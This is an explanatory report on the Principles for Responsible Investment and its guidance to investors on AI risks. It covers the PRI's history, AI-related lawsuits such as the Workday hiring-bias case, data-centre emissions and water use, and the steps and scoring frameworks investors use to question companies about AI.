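# The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) and its guidance to investors on responsible AI

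## What is the PRI, and what has it published on AI?

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) are six voluntary commitments for investors, and also the name of the London-based organisation that promotes them. The commitments concern environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, such as a company's carbon emissions, its treatment of workers, and how its board supervises management. The PRI's signatories are investors and firms that sell services to investors. PRI staff were writing about artificial intelligence (AI) by 2019, but most of what the organisation has told signatories about it dates from 2026.

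### The organisation and its principles

In early 2005, Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, invited a group of the world's largest institutional investors to draw up principles for responsible investment. Twenty people from institutions in 12 countries drew them up, with support from some 70 experts from the investment industry, intergovernmental organisations and civil society. Annan launched the principles at the New York Stock Exchange in April 2006. The PRI is an investor initiative and not part of the UN, but it has two UN partners, the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative and the Global Compact, the UN's programme for responsible business.

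Most signatories are asset owners or investment managers. Asset owners are institutions, such as pension funds and insurers, that hold money for other people and often hire investment managers to invest it. In private funds, which typically buy stakes in companies not traded on a stock exchange, the manager is the general partner (GP) and the investors who supply the money are limited partners (LPs).

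Signatories promise to consider ESG issues when they analyse and choose investments, and after they buy them, as owners. They also promise to seek ESG disclosure from the companies they invest in, promote the principles within the industry, work together, and report on their progress. The promise about ownership is the basis of stewardship, which is investors' use of their influence over companies and policy through dialogue, votes and shareholder resolutions. Engagement is the dialogue part of stewardship, in which an investor asks a company to explain or change what it does.

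Signatories commit to the six principles only "where consistent with our fiduciary responsibilities", according to the preamble reproduced in the PRI's *Global Responsible Investment Trends* (2024). Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to manage money in the interest of the people it belongs to. The PRI's founding argument is that ESG issues can affect how investments perform, so an investor who ignores them may be failing in that duty. The argument is strongest where an issue is financially material, meaning likely to affect a company's value or an investor's returns, and weaker where a company profits from doing harm. Signatories mostly describe their work in these financial terms. *AUM in Action*, a Sustainable Investor news report on PRI data from 4,327 signatories, says 74% have policies that tie responsible investment to fiduciary duty.

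According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the PRI had 5,261 signatories at the end of March 2025: 4,018 investment managers, 748 asset owners and 495 service providers. Their assets totalled US$139.6 trillion, up from US$128.4 trillion a year earlier. The number of signatories fell over the same year from 5,345, the figure in the *Annual Report 2024*, as 344 organisations joined and 429 left, some through mergers. Of the 380 asset owners that reported in full in 2025, 43% were pension funds, the largest group, and 29% were insurers.

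Signatories have few binding obligations. The principles set no standard of performance, but investors must report to the PRI on how they apply them. Since 2018 they have also had to meet three minimum requirements: a responsible investment policy that covers at least half of their assets, someone responsible for carrying it out, and oversight by senior management. The PRI works confidentially for two years with any signatory that falls short, then removes it if nothing has improved. Such removals are rare. The PRI removed five signatories in 2020, two after the 2023 reporting round, and none of the 109 that fell short in the 2024 round.

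Reporting has meanwhile become lighter. In 2024 it was optional for investors that had reported and met the requirements the year before, and 65% of those eligible filed a report. In 2026 signatories had until 29 July to file, and *The 2026 PRI Reporting Window Closes 29 July* (Daskam Smith and Riedl, 2026) states that the detailed breakdown of their assets would no longer be public.

None of the three minimum requirements concerns AI, so a signatory can meet them without having a position on AI or reading what the PRI publishes about it.

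### The record on AI

The earliest item is *AI and responsible investing* (Gerritsen and Archer, 2019), an article by two PRI employees. It appeared on a conference organiser's website on 31 October 2019, two weeks before an event at which one of them was due to speak. The article is mainly about how investors could use AI to improve their decisions, raise productivity, anticipate what clients want and sift more data. One example is Arabesque, an asset manager that reviewed 65,000 data points when it selected stocks. The article adds, as qualifications, that automation might threaten some 30% of jobs by the mid-2030s, that facial recognition could discriminate, and that mistakes would be harder to trace with no human in the process. It includes very little about how investors could raise these risks with companies.

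The PRI turned to AI companies as investments in a blog post on venture capital, the business of funding young companies. Ravit Dotan, an independent AI ethics consultant, and Daram Pandian, of the PRI's private equity and venture capital team, wrote it after leading a workshop for the PRI's Venture Capital Network. The post almost certainly dates from late 2022. It cites a source from that year and describes the EU's AI Act as a law still to be passed, and its serial number on the PRI's website is about a hundred above that of an article in the signatory update that the PRI (2022) issued for July to September. Dotan and Pandian argue for starting early because a fund manager (GP) can shape a start-up's habits before growth makes them hard to change. They sketch some ways to evaluate a start-up's AI ethics and report a difficulty that emerged in the workshop.

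Dotan and Pandian wrote that some GPs may feel fiduciary duty bars them from considering harms that don't threaten the fund's returns, a difficulty already implicit in the preamble. For example, a GP might be considering a social media company whose algorithms may addict users and damage their mental health without hurting returns. Dotan and Pandian recommended that GPs tell LPs, especially when raising money, how much AI ethics will count in choosing investments. They also referred readers to earlier PRI work on how investors can pursue such goals within their legal duties. A GP who has told its LPs what to expect no longer has to guess at their wishes, but it can still tell them that AI ethics will count for very little.

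In 2023, PRI staff responded to the November 2022 release of ChatGPT by opening an online forum for signatories, *Investor Approaches to Generative AI*. They asked signatories what key risks and opportunities their organisations had identified, how they were considering the possible good and bad effects of generative AI on ESG issues, and how these risks and opportunities were informing their investment decisions, stewardship and policy advocacy. Staff also invited them to share useful reading. The forum has 76 members, while the PRI has more than 5,000 signatories. In the forum, the PRI offered no method for judging a company and no list of things to demand of one.

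In 2023 and 2024, the PRI offered investors a forum for discussing AI rather than written guidance. The guidance chapter of its annual report for the year to March 2024 covers responsible investment policies, biodiversity and net zero, but not AI. In October 2025, the list *All Discussion paper articles* on the PRI's website included titles on tax fairness, short selling and the circular economy, but none on AI.

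Other bodies did write manuals in those years. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published a framework for investors in April 2024. Keck (2024) wrote in the announcement that no specific guidance on analysing AI-related ESG risks had existed until then. CSIRO was promoting its own product, but the claim fits the PRI's record. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024) followed in June, and its contributors included a senior executive of the Canadian pension manager CPP Investments.

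The PRI's next item returned to AI as a tool for investors. It was a podcast interview, dated 16 July 2025 in the PRI's *All Podcast articles*, with Lorenzo Saa, chief sustainability officer of Clarity AI, which supplies technology for sustainable investing. According to the PRI's (2025) summary, Saa argued that AI makes analysts more productive and gives them deeper insight, and he urged investors to adopt it while staying open with clients about its use. The interview was not about how to assess companies that build or sell AI.

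The PRI returned to that subject in March 2026 with a post by Thomas Abrams, then its head of human rights, social and governance issues. The post is the closest the PRI has come to publishing general guidance on AI. Abrams grouped the risks under four themes the PRI already worked on (human rights, climate, nature and governance) and listed eight first steps for investors who want to raise AI with companies. He wrote for people unsure where to begin, and reassured them that many of the questions are old ones about accountability, risk management and international standards. If he is right, a signatory can start with the stewardship methods it already has. He acknowledged that new principles may become necessary as the technology matures.

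Soon after, the PRI released a two-part podcast, *The role of investors in the age of AI* (2026). Cambria Allen-Ratzlaff, the PRI's interim chief executive, spoke with Michael Benedict Yamoah of EOS at Federated Hermes, which engages with companies on behalf of institutional investors; Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic and investing group; and Oumou Ly, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. The first part, released on 28 April, covered why AI is a sustainability issue. The guests argued that AI will affect companies in every industry, so an investor with holdings across the whole economy cannot avoid it by staying out of technology shares. The second part, released on 5 May, covered practice. The PRI wrote in its summary that no perfect framework exists yet and that investors should begin without one.

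The focus widened again after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva in 2026. In a post about the meeting, Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams of the PRI described AI governance as a system-level issue that goes beyond the risks of any single company or portfolio. They were most struck by how little the speakers in Geneva had to do with investment. They wanted investors to give governments evidence of where AI risk becomes financially material, help make policy, and examine how much of their own money depends on a few countries and developers. The PRI's own commitments in the post are more tentative. It is bringing signatories together to share evidence and is still "exploring" how to support them in policy work.

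AI was also a topic at PRI in Person, the organisation's annual conference, in Amsterdam in October 2026. The provisional agenda included a 50-minute debate in the main auditorium on the motion that AI demands a climate-style investor response, and a two-hour Labour Rights Investor Network session titled "Workers at the Center of AI".

### Whose views these are, and why there is no manual

Little of this formally commits the PRI. The venture capital post carries a notice that its authors write in their individual capacity and that there is no "house view". Under a similar notice on Abrams's post, a PRI blog does not necessarily represent a PRI view, readers should not treat it as advice, and mentioning an investor as an example is not an endorsement. The PRI offers its podcasts for information only and does not endorse guests' comments, and speakers at its conference speak for themselves.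 The annual reports are different, since the opinions in the 2025 report are those of PRI Association, the body behind the initiative, unless the report states otherwise.

In practice, the PRI's views and those of its staff are harder to separate. Abrams lists five things that "we" are doing, and he and Sparwasser Soroka write of what was striking "for the PRI". Their accounts of the PRI's activities are probably best read as the organisation's own, and their suggestions to investors as the views of informed staff.

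One of Abrams's five lines of work is directing signatories to tools that others have made. He writes that the PRI brings in expert organisations to draw on existing expertise "rather than duplicating work". For more detail, his post refers readers to the OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for responsible AI, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, a 2024 toolkit on AI and human rights from the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition of investors on ethical AI, which won a PRI award in 2025.

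Avoiding duplication clearly saves work, and by 2026 there was plenty of guidance to duplicate. The policy explains the PRI's earlier silence less well, because hardly any such guidance existed in 2023. The PRI also does not leave every subject to others. On biodiversity, it interviewed 38 signatories, wrote a technical guide and an introductory one, and set up Spring, a programme in which investors engage with companies together. There is also some doubt about how well the borrowed tools suit investors. Abrams calls them relevant to investors and says that many suit readers without technical training. Jurgens said on the PRI's own podcast a few weeks later that few of the many frameworks for managing AI risk had been built with institutional investors in mind, and that the market still had no shared standard like the one it has for climate.

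Any guidance from the PRI itself would probably start with the working group of signatories that Abrams mentions, which is to inform the PRI's "current and future work" on AI. He does not say when the group will have results or whether it will publish them.

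## Which AI risks does the PRI tell investors to look for?

In his March 2026 post, Abrams illustrates each of his four headings (human rights, climate, nature and governance) with one piece of evidence. He also names misinformation, job losses and cybersecurity weaknesses. He says less about how harm to a job applicant or a river causes losses for shareholders.

Abrams recommends a guide that is more helpful on this, *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, by Makinde and Lee of SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that helps investors use their rights as shareholders. It distinguishes three ways in which a risk can matter. A risk has financial materiality if it costs the company money, for example through legal settlements or lost customers. It has impact materiality if it affects people or the environment, whether or not it affects profits, and systemic materiality if it affects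 assets across industries or countries. One harm can be material in more than one way. For example, a biased hiring tool harms applicants as soon as the company uses it, but it costs the company money only when someone sues, a regulator acts or customers leave.

### Human rights

Abrams lists inequality, discrimination, loss of privacy and opaque decisions. His example is Workday, an American company whose software processes job applications for employers. He writes that in May 2025 a federal court certified a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, and that the court indicated AI vendors might be directly liable, not only the employers that use their tools. Both statements are accurate, but the certification was a smaller step than it sounds.

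Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its system without success. In July 2024, the court let the case against Workday, a software vendor, proceed on the theory that it acts as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). Mobley's age claim is one of disparate impact, so he must prove that Workday's tools put older applicants at a significant disadvantage, but not that the company meant to discriminate. Judge Rita Lin applied a test close to plausibility in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The order only allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join, and she did not find that the software discriminates.

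The case has grown since then. In March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, which Workday had disputed. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). The plaintiffs now also want to bring class actions over race, sex and disability.

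More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that employers decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case contains no ages. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, nearly four years after Mobley sued.

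The alleged harm has already led to legal costs for Workday's shareholders. Those costs could grow much larger, because the company told the court that the proposed classes could include millions of applicants. Other vendors of hiring software could face the same theory of liability. American regulators may not find such problems before investors do. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that in April 2025 President Trump ordered two federal enforcement agencies to stop using the disparate impact theory.

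HR Dive describes another lawsuit that involves privacy and opaque decisions, two risks for which Abrams gives no example. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold AI gathered personal information from unverified sources and used it to rank job candidates without their knowledge. Candidates who don't know about a score can't correct it, and an employer that relies on the score may not know why it is rejecting people.

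### Climate and nature

On climate, Abrams cites Google's disclosures, which put its 2024 emissions about 51% above their 2019 level. ESG Dive reported that emissions rose another 18% in 2025, to 81% above 2019. This was the largest annual increase Google has ever reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

Abrams names energy demand from AI as a primary contributor to the rise in Google's emissions. e-mc2.gr's *Google's emissions up 51%* quotes Google's explanation for 2024, which was "increases in supply chain emissions". Supply chain emissions also rose by 25% in 2025 and made up 80% of the total, while emissions from purchased electricity fell by 3%, although Google used 37% more of it. AI is still behind much of the growth, because the supply chain includes making servers and building data centres. But an investor who asks only about electricity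 will miss most of the emissions. Abrams also writes that the rise led Google to call its 2030 net zero target a "moonshot", but Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says the target was "intentionally aspirational" from the start.

The 3% fall depends on the accounting method. A company can count the emissions of the electricity it has contracted to buy, or the average emissions of the grids it draws on. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives both figures for Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2025: 2.8 million tonnes by the first method and 15.1 million by the second. The gap is a rough measure of how much Alphabet's record depends on clean energy contracts. These could become scarcer or more expensive, which is one way a climate problem becomes a financial cost. Another is local opposition to data centres over electricity prices and water, which could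 delay construction. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026) describes this opposition as growing across the United States. Google estimates that nine of its products helped customers avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, three times its own footprint, but even if the estimate is right, those savings don't lower Google's own costs.

Under nature, Abrams lists pressure on water, minerals and land, and cites a Bloomberg finding that around two-thirds of data centres built or in development since 2022 are in water-stressed regions. He does not mention that this figure covers only the United States, according to a news agency report in Central Chronicle, *US data centers drain water from areas that need it most*. Five states account for 72% of the new centres in high-stress areas. Worldwide, about 40% of existing data centres are in areas of high or extremely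 high water stress, according to a report by the water technology company Xylem cited by The Information.

More recently, the Guardian found that 517 of 809 planned US data centres are on land that had been in drought within the past year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*. This figure is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's, because drought is a temporary shortage and water stress a lasting one, but neither suggests that developers are avoiding dry places.

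Tom's Hardware, citing the same Xylem research, also reports that cooling data centres will account for only about 4% of the extra water AI needs by 2050. Power stations and chip factories use water too, and 29% of chip factories are in extremely water-stressed areas. A shareholder in a chip maker may therefore have more reason to worry about water than Abrams's example suggests. However, AI's total water use equals only about 3.7% of what industry uses worldwide. The financial risk is mostly local, because a particular plant may lose its permit, pay more for water or have to cut production.

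### Governance, misinformation and jobs

The governance heading covers weak internal controls, cybersecurity, dependence on a few vendors and opaque decisions. Abrams cites an analysis of more than 3,000 US-listed companies by ISS Governance, which advises shareholders on voting. Only around 8% disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. Because the figure measures disclosure, a board that oversees AI without disclosing it counts among the other 92%. The figure is good evidence that shareholders can't see what boards are doing, but much weaker evidence that boards are doing nothing. Abrams doesn't give the year of the analysis, and boards' practices may have changed since.

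Poor oversight of AI rarely costs a company money directly, but it makes other costs more likely. Directors who don't know where their company uses AI will probably learn of a biased tool from a lawsuit, or of a security hole from a breach. Relying on vendors spreads the damage further, since one supplier's failure can disrupt all its customers at once.

Abrams mentions misinformation only once, in a list. Misinformation could cost a company money by bringing regulation or driving away users and advertisers. Many shareholders already take the risk seriously. Makinde and Lee report that in 2024, proposals for annual reports on misinformation from generative AI won 53.6% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. A similar proposal at Microsoft won 21% of all votes.

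Job losses fit the financial argument least well. An employer that replaces staff with software saves on wages, and its shareholders may gain. The workers, the businesses where they used to spend money, and governments bear the costs. Makinde and Lee therefore classify employment as a systemic matter. Abrams's main statistic on the scale of change is a World Economic Forum estimate that AI and information processing will affect 86% of businesses by 2030, but this doesn't measure how many people will lose work.

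### From single companies to the whole system

The venture capital post had a shorter list. Dotan and Pandian named racial inequality, disruption of democracy and the "extraordinarily high carbon emissions" of AI, citing research on training language models. They said these risks could cost investors through effects on reputation, compliance and the value of the start-up. They also thought that the risk depended on the use, and distinguished software that improves a production process from software that collects personal data. By March 2026 the list no longer included elections but had added water, jobs and board oversight. Concern about carbon had shifted from training individual models to building and powering data centres.

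After the UN meeting in Geneva, Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams added a system-level risk, which an investor cannot escape by choosing other companies. They report that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and that the United States alone has 75%. They take this to mean that 191 of the UN's 193 member states lack independent computing capability, but other countries must hold the remaining 10%, and the count leaves out smaller clusters. Most countries still depend on foreign suppliers for advanced AI, and a trade dispute or an export ban could cut off access to it for companies that have nothing to do with building it.

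For investors, concentration also appears in share indices, company valuations and the money flowing into data centres. A fund can avoid part of this risk by holding fewer technology shares. A pension fund that tracks the whole market is much less able to do so, and selling shares wouldn't protect the other companies it invests in if their AI supplier failed. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams write that signatories raise this risk less often than others.

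They also argue that proof of an AI risk usually arrives after the harm, when policy may be too late to help. They call this the "evidence dilemma". They conclude that because the harm could be large and could come soon, a lack of proof doesn't justify inaction, and evidence need only be "timely, directional and useful".

The Workday case supports this argument. Thousands of people have joined a lawsuit and years have passed, but the data still doesn't include ages, and waiting longer won't help unless someone collects them. The argument is much weaker for energy and water, because Google publishes its emissions every year and analysts can map data centres before construction. That evidence is available in time, but it's unclear whether anyone will act on it.

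The argument also supports taking action without showing which action investors should take. Asking a company to test its hiring software takes little effort, and the request is easy to drop if the worry proves mistaken. Selling a large holding or lobbying for a strict law could do lasting damage if the fear is wrong, so these steps should require better evidence. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams ask investors to tell governments where AI risk becomes financially material, but by then the harm has often happened. To give early warning, investors would have to report harm to people before it affects returns.

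### Harm that costs the investor nothing

In Dotan and Pandian's example of a social media company that may addict its users without hurting returns, none of these costs arises, because nobody sues, regulators do nothing and the users stay. A fund manager (GP) has a serious argument against turning the company down. The money belongs to the fund's investors (LPs), who invested it to earn a return, and a GP who refuses a profitable deal to protect strangers is giving up the LPs' returns to satisfy its own conscience.

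The reply is in a footnote to the post, which cites two PRI publications. *A Legal Framework for Impact* covers legal duties. *Why and how investors should act on human rights*, which the PRI wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, goes further and says that investors have a responsibility to respect human rights in addition to their fiduciary duty. This responsibility is based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Investors should judge severity from the viewpoint of the people affected, by how serious the harm is, how many people suffer it and whether anyone can put it right, rather than by financial materiality. Paying good pensions does not offset the harm, and a manager has the responsibility even if the client's contract never mentions human rights.

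In the example, this means the GP first finds out how badly the product affects users' mental health, how many users it affects and whether they recover. If the answers are bad, the GP should use its influence, which is probably greatest before it invests, while the founders still need its money. It could make changes to the algorithm a condition of the deal and invest elsewhere if the founders refused.

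The reply gives a willing GP good reasons to act, but it doesn't settle the legal objection. Fiduciary duty is legally binding, unlike the Guiding Principles. The PRI writes that investors must deliver good investment outcomes "whilst also addressing" social harm, which assumes they can do both. The PRI doesn't say which duty prevails when they can't. The laws it cites, such as the EU's disclosure rules for investors, mainly require investors to look for harm or report it. The paper accepts that some investors will stay invested in a harmful company because selling would prevent them from fulfilling their mandate, provided they document and explain the decision. That exception wouldn't help a GP who has yet to invest.

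Two considerations could narrow the conflict. The PRI points out that checks for harm to people can reveal problems that later become financially material, so the GP may be wrong to think the harm won't affect returns. A pension fund that invests in the GP's fund may also own shares in hundreds of other companies, some of which could lose money if their workers or customers are unwell. Refusing the deal might then benefit the pension fund financially, though one start-up's share of that loss would be hard to measure.

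### Advanced AI

None of the three posts mentions loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. Nor do they mention the safety tests that developers run on frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams come closest to raising loss of control near the start of their post, where they quote UN Secretary-General António Guterres's warning that today's generation may be the last that can decide how people and machines live together. They then turn to geopolitics and markets. Makinde and Lee list "control of technologies" among systemic factors, but the phrase could equally refer to who owns the technology.

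The omission is odd because the PRI's staff have started to write about system-level risk, and investors couldn't protect themselves by choosing different shares if people lost control of advanced AI. It also means that a signatory working through Abrams's four headings would ask Alphabet about discrimination, electricity, water and its board, but might never ask what the company's most powerful models can do or who has tested them.

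## How does the PRI suggest investors assess and question a company?

How much an investor can learn about a company's AI depends partly on whether it asks before or after investing. A venture capital fund can examine a start-up closely and set conditions before it invests. A pension fund that already owns a small part of a listed company can ask questions and vote. The PRI's venture capital post of about 2022 covers the first situation, and Abrams's post of March 2026 mainly suits the second.

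### Evaluating a start-up

Dotan and Pandian describe three ways for a fund manager (GP) to evaluate a start-up's AI ethics. The one that requires the fewest resources is to classify the product by its application. The EU's AI Act sorts applications into levels of risk, from unacceptable to low, and a GP can use those levels even where the law doesn't apply. Software that scans job applications is high-risk, for example, and a spam filter is low-risk. A GP can use this method to decide which start-ups to examine closely, but will learn little about how responsibly each one acts, because a careful and a careless maker of hiring software get the same rating.

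A GP can also pay outside specialists, such as AI ethics auditors, to examine the system itself. Dotan and Pandian recommend this especially for later-stage start-ups, because their products are mature enough to test. The remaining method is to look at how the start-up works, including whether its staff consider ethics when they develop the product. A start-up with good habits is more likely to notice problems and fix them. This method suits a young company whose product may change several times, though the GP must rely heavily on what the founders say about themselves.

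All three methods can begin during screening and due diligence, when the GP talks to the founders or brings in an auditor. The GP can then record the results in its scorecard and the investment memo, the internal paper that makes the case for a deal. If it decides to invest, it can put its expectations into the term sheet, which sets out the main conditions, or into a side agreement. After the deal, a GP with enough influence can push to put AI ethics metrics and reporting on the start-up's board agenda. Participants in the PRI's workshop also wanted training for founders and GPs' deal teams. That seems sensible, since a deal team will get little out of any of the methods if it can't judge the answers.

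### Eight steps for a company already in the portfolio

An investor with hundreds of holdings can't question them all at once. Guests on the PRI podcast suggest mapping where AI is used in the portfolio, identifying the main uses, and then assessing risks such as cybersecurity, compliance and legal liability. The AI Act's risk levels would also help investors decide which companies to approach first.

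Abrams lists eight steps for the conversation itself, each one line long, but doesn't say which matter most. *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) provides some evidence on that. It is a framework that CSIRO, Australia's science agency, developed with the fund manager Alphinity after they interviewed 28 listed companies. About a third of the companies they invited declined, some because their use of AI was immature, so the typical company is probably less prepared than those in the sample.

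The first step is to find out which AI systems the company is using, which the board may not know. *Artificial Intelligence*, an engagement guide by Neervoort and Rang from the International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), cites a 2022 Institute of Directors survey in which 86% of organisations were using some form of AI without the board's awareness. The second step is to clarify which directors are accountable for AI, and the third is to assess how the company identifies, monitors and escalates AI risks. Many of the companies that Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed reported to their boards on AI only as matters arose, whereas climate change or health and safety can be a standing agenda item.

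The fourth step is to check whether the company is ready for new rules in the countries where it operates. The fifth is to review its human rights due diligence, meaning how it looks for harm to workers, people whose data it uses and affected communities. In the interviews, companies talked about privacy and cybersecurity but none raised human rights as a concern, so investors will probably have to bring up the subject themselves.

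Sixth, the investor should understand how much energy and water the company's AI needs. This matters most at companies that own data centres or rent a lot of computing power. UNEP FI's *Data Centres and AI Services Sector Brief* gives more detailed guidance to banks that lend to such companies. Seventh, the investor should seek transparency about uses, safeguards and reporting. Of the companies interviewed, 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI but only 10% had published one, so an investor who finds no policy on a company's website should ask for it before concluding that none exists.

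The eighth step is to make sure that the company has up-to-date procurement processes and sets requirements for its technology suppliers. Abrams lists this step last, but it should come near the top for most companies because they buy their AI. Neervoort and Rang cite research suggesting that third-party tools cause more than half of all AI failures, and many of the companies that Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed had not considered managing AI risk through procurement.

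The podcast guests advise investors to follow an AI system through its whole life, from development and deployment to its effects on people and the resulting liabilities. AI systems keep changing after a company starts to use them, so if an investor completed all eight steps in one meeting, the answers would soon be out of date. Abrams also wants regular due diligence.

### An illustration: a retailer that buys a hiring tool

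Suppose a listed supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants. The questions and answers below are invented to illustrate Abrams's steps, since he gives no wording for either.

| Step | Question to the board | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | Where do you use AI in hiring, and what does each tool decide? | "AI makes our hiring more efficient." | A list of tools, suppliers and countries, and the point at which each tool ranks or rejects people |
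| Board accountability | Which directors oversee these tools? | "Management deals with that." | A named committee that gets a report at least once a year and can stop a tool |
| Risk management | How would you hear about a problem? | "The IT department monitors its systems." | A named manager, a log of incidents, and a set point at which the board must know |
| Regulatory readiness | Which laws cover the tool where you hire? | "Our lawyers are following developments." | A list of laws by country, with the date of the latest bias audit where one is compulsory |
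| Human rights due diligence | Who has checked whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants? | "The supplier assures us that it is fair." | The company's own test results by group, and a person to whom applicants can appeal |
| Energy and water | How much does the tool add to your footprint? | "Our offices use renewable power." | The supplier's figures, or an estimate showing that the amount is small |
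| Transparency | What do applicants and shareholders learn about the tool? | "It's in our privacy notice." | A clear notice before people apply, and a published policy with results |
| Procurement | What must the supplier do under the contract? | "We use its standard terms." | Share data for audits, give notice of changes to the model, and help to investigate complaints |

The answer about due diligence is the most revealing because the company can support it with a number. Suppose the tool passes 30 of every 100 applicants under forty to the next stage, but only 18 of every 100 older ones. Older applicants pass at 60% of the younger group's rate. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for, but a board that has the figure can find out why it exists. Calculating the figure requires someone to collect applicants' ages, which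 is one of the problems in the Workday case, so the contract with the supplier matters as much as the test. The energy question hardly matters for this tool, and a short answer is enough.

Abrams doesn't say what to do after a weak answer. An obvious first step is to make a specific request with a deadline, such as a list of tools within three months or an independent bias test within six. The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI (2026) lists what investors can do next. They can coordinate with other investors and file a shareholder resolution. If that fails, they can vote against directors or, if their mandate allows, sell the shares and say publicly why. The OECD wrote this list for investors in companies that develop AI, but the same actions work at a company that uses it, such as a supermarket.

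The company's early answers affect what the investor can do later. An investor can vote against the director responsible for the hiring tool only if the company has said who that is. A fund that tracks an index usually can't sell its shares in a company, so its votes matter more.

### Two fuller tools

The ICGN is a network of investors and others concerned with how companies are run. In 2024 it published a guide by Neervoort and Rang that contains ten questions for boards. Several cover topics that Abrams omits, including whether AI is part of the company's strategy, how directors learn enough to oversee it, and who would be held responsible for a controversy. Others concern whether the company will retrain staff whose work it automates, how it will measure success, and whether people can bring complaints. The supermarket's investor could use most of the questions unchanged.

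Neervoort and Rang suggest asking whether the company has identified any biases. A company that has never looked for them can truthfully answer no, so the investor should also ask how it checked. The guide has no scores or model answers, so two investors could reach opposite conclusions from the same reply.

Alphinity and CSIRO provide a scored assessment with three stages and a template for each. An investor first rates how material a company's uses of AI are, then gives the company a point for each of ten signs of good governance. These include a director with technology experience, a public policy, extra oversight of sensitive uses and internal tracking of incidents. Up to three points is weak, four to seven moderate, and eight or more strong. The last stage has 42 detailed questions based on Australia's AI ethics principles. The investor scores each question from 0 to 5 and can filter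 the questions by whether the company buys or develops AI. Alphinity and CSIRO recommend the full set where a company has high-risk uses and a poor governance score, whereas Abrams has no rule for when to investigate further.

The framework includes a worked example of an Australian consumer company that scores five out of ten. The company has board oversight and an internal policy that bans high-risk uses such as facial recognition for surveillance in stores, but it has no public policy, targets or staff awareness programme, and it doesn't track AI incidents. After the detailed questions, the investor has four requests for the company, including a published policy and an assessment of the effects on society. Giving investors specific requests to make is the framework's most useful feature.

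In *Integrating ESG and AI*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) explain that an investor rates the impact of a use of AI by counting how many of nine environmental and social topics it affects. Eight or nine make the impact high, four to seven medium, and three or fewer low. These scores deserve some caution because they count benefits the same as harms and leave out severity. The supermarket's hiring tool affects perhaps four topics (diversity, human rights, labour and privacy), so its impact is medium however many people it wrongly rejects. A separate rating for regulatory risk partly corrects this by treating résumé scanning as high-risk.

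The template could also miss the recruitment tool altogether. Lee and colleagues list three uses of AI for each of nine industries, and none of the 27 is recruitment. Investors can add other uses, but they have to think of them themselves. All ten points in the governance score are for policies and processes, so a company could score ten even if its software discriminates. The framework is probably practical, because the investors on the project team tried out successive versions in their own work for nearly five months. But Lee and colleagues wrote within months of its release, too early to know whether companies with high scores go on to have fewer problems.

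Both tools date from early 2024. Alphinity and CSIRO's regulatory ratings follow the EU's AI Act as it stood then, so an investor should check them against current law before relying on them.

### What the OECD guidance adds

Abrams tells investors to review a company's human rights due diligence, and the OECD guidance describes what they should expect to find. Due diligence has six steps: adopt policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help remedy harm that has occurred. Companies should deal first with the most likely and most severe harms. The OECD judges severity by the same tests as the PRI's human rights paper, and these tests would fill the gap in Lee and colleagues' count.

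The OECD also distinguishes between companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies linked to it only through a business relationship. If the supermarket's tool wrongly rejects older applicants, the supermarket has probably caused the harm and should remedy it, for example by reconsidering those applicants or compensating them. The software company has probably contributed if it sold a tool likely to discriminate without putting adequate safeguards in place, and should remedy its share. A shareholder with a small stake is probably only linked to the harm. It should use its influence to get the applicants a remedy, but it doesn't owe them compensation itself. None of Abrams's eight steps covers remedy, so an investor who follows them might persuade the supermarket to fix the tool without asking about the applicants it had already rejected.

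The OECD's guidance is voluntary, and civil society groups wanted more from it. According to OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it is useful but fails to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD deliberately left out a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. That is reasonable for a large company with its own specialists, but an investor new to the subject will need a list from somewhere else, and Abrams's four headings are a fair start.

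### Companies that build frontier models

Abrams's steps fit a company that buys AI better than one that builds it. The first step covers the systems a company deploys, and the last covers its suppliers. The steps on the board, risk management and regulation apply equally to a developer, and the step on energy and water applies more. But no step covers what a developer's most powerful models can do. An investor could ask which dangerous abilities the company tested for, who outside the company checked the results, and what result would have led the company to stop the release.

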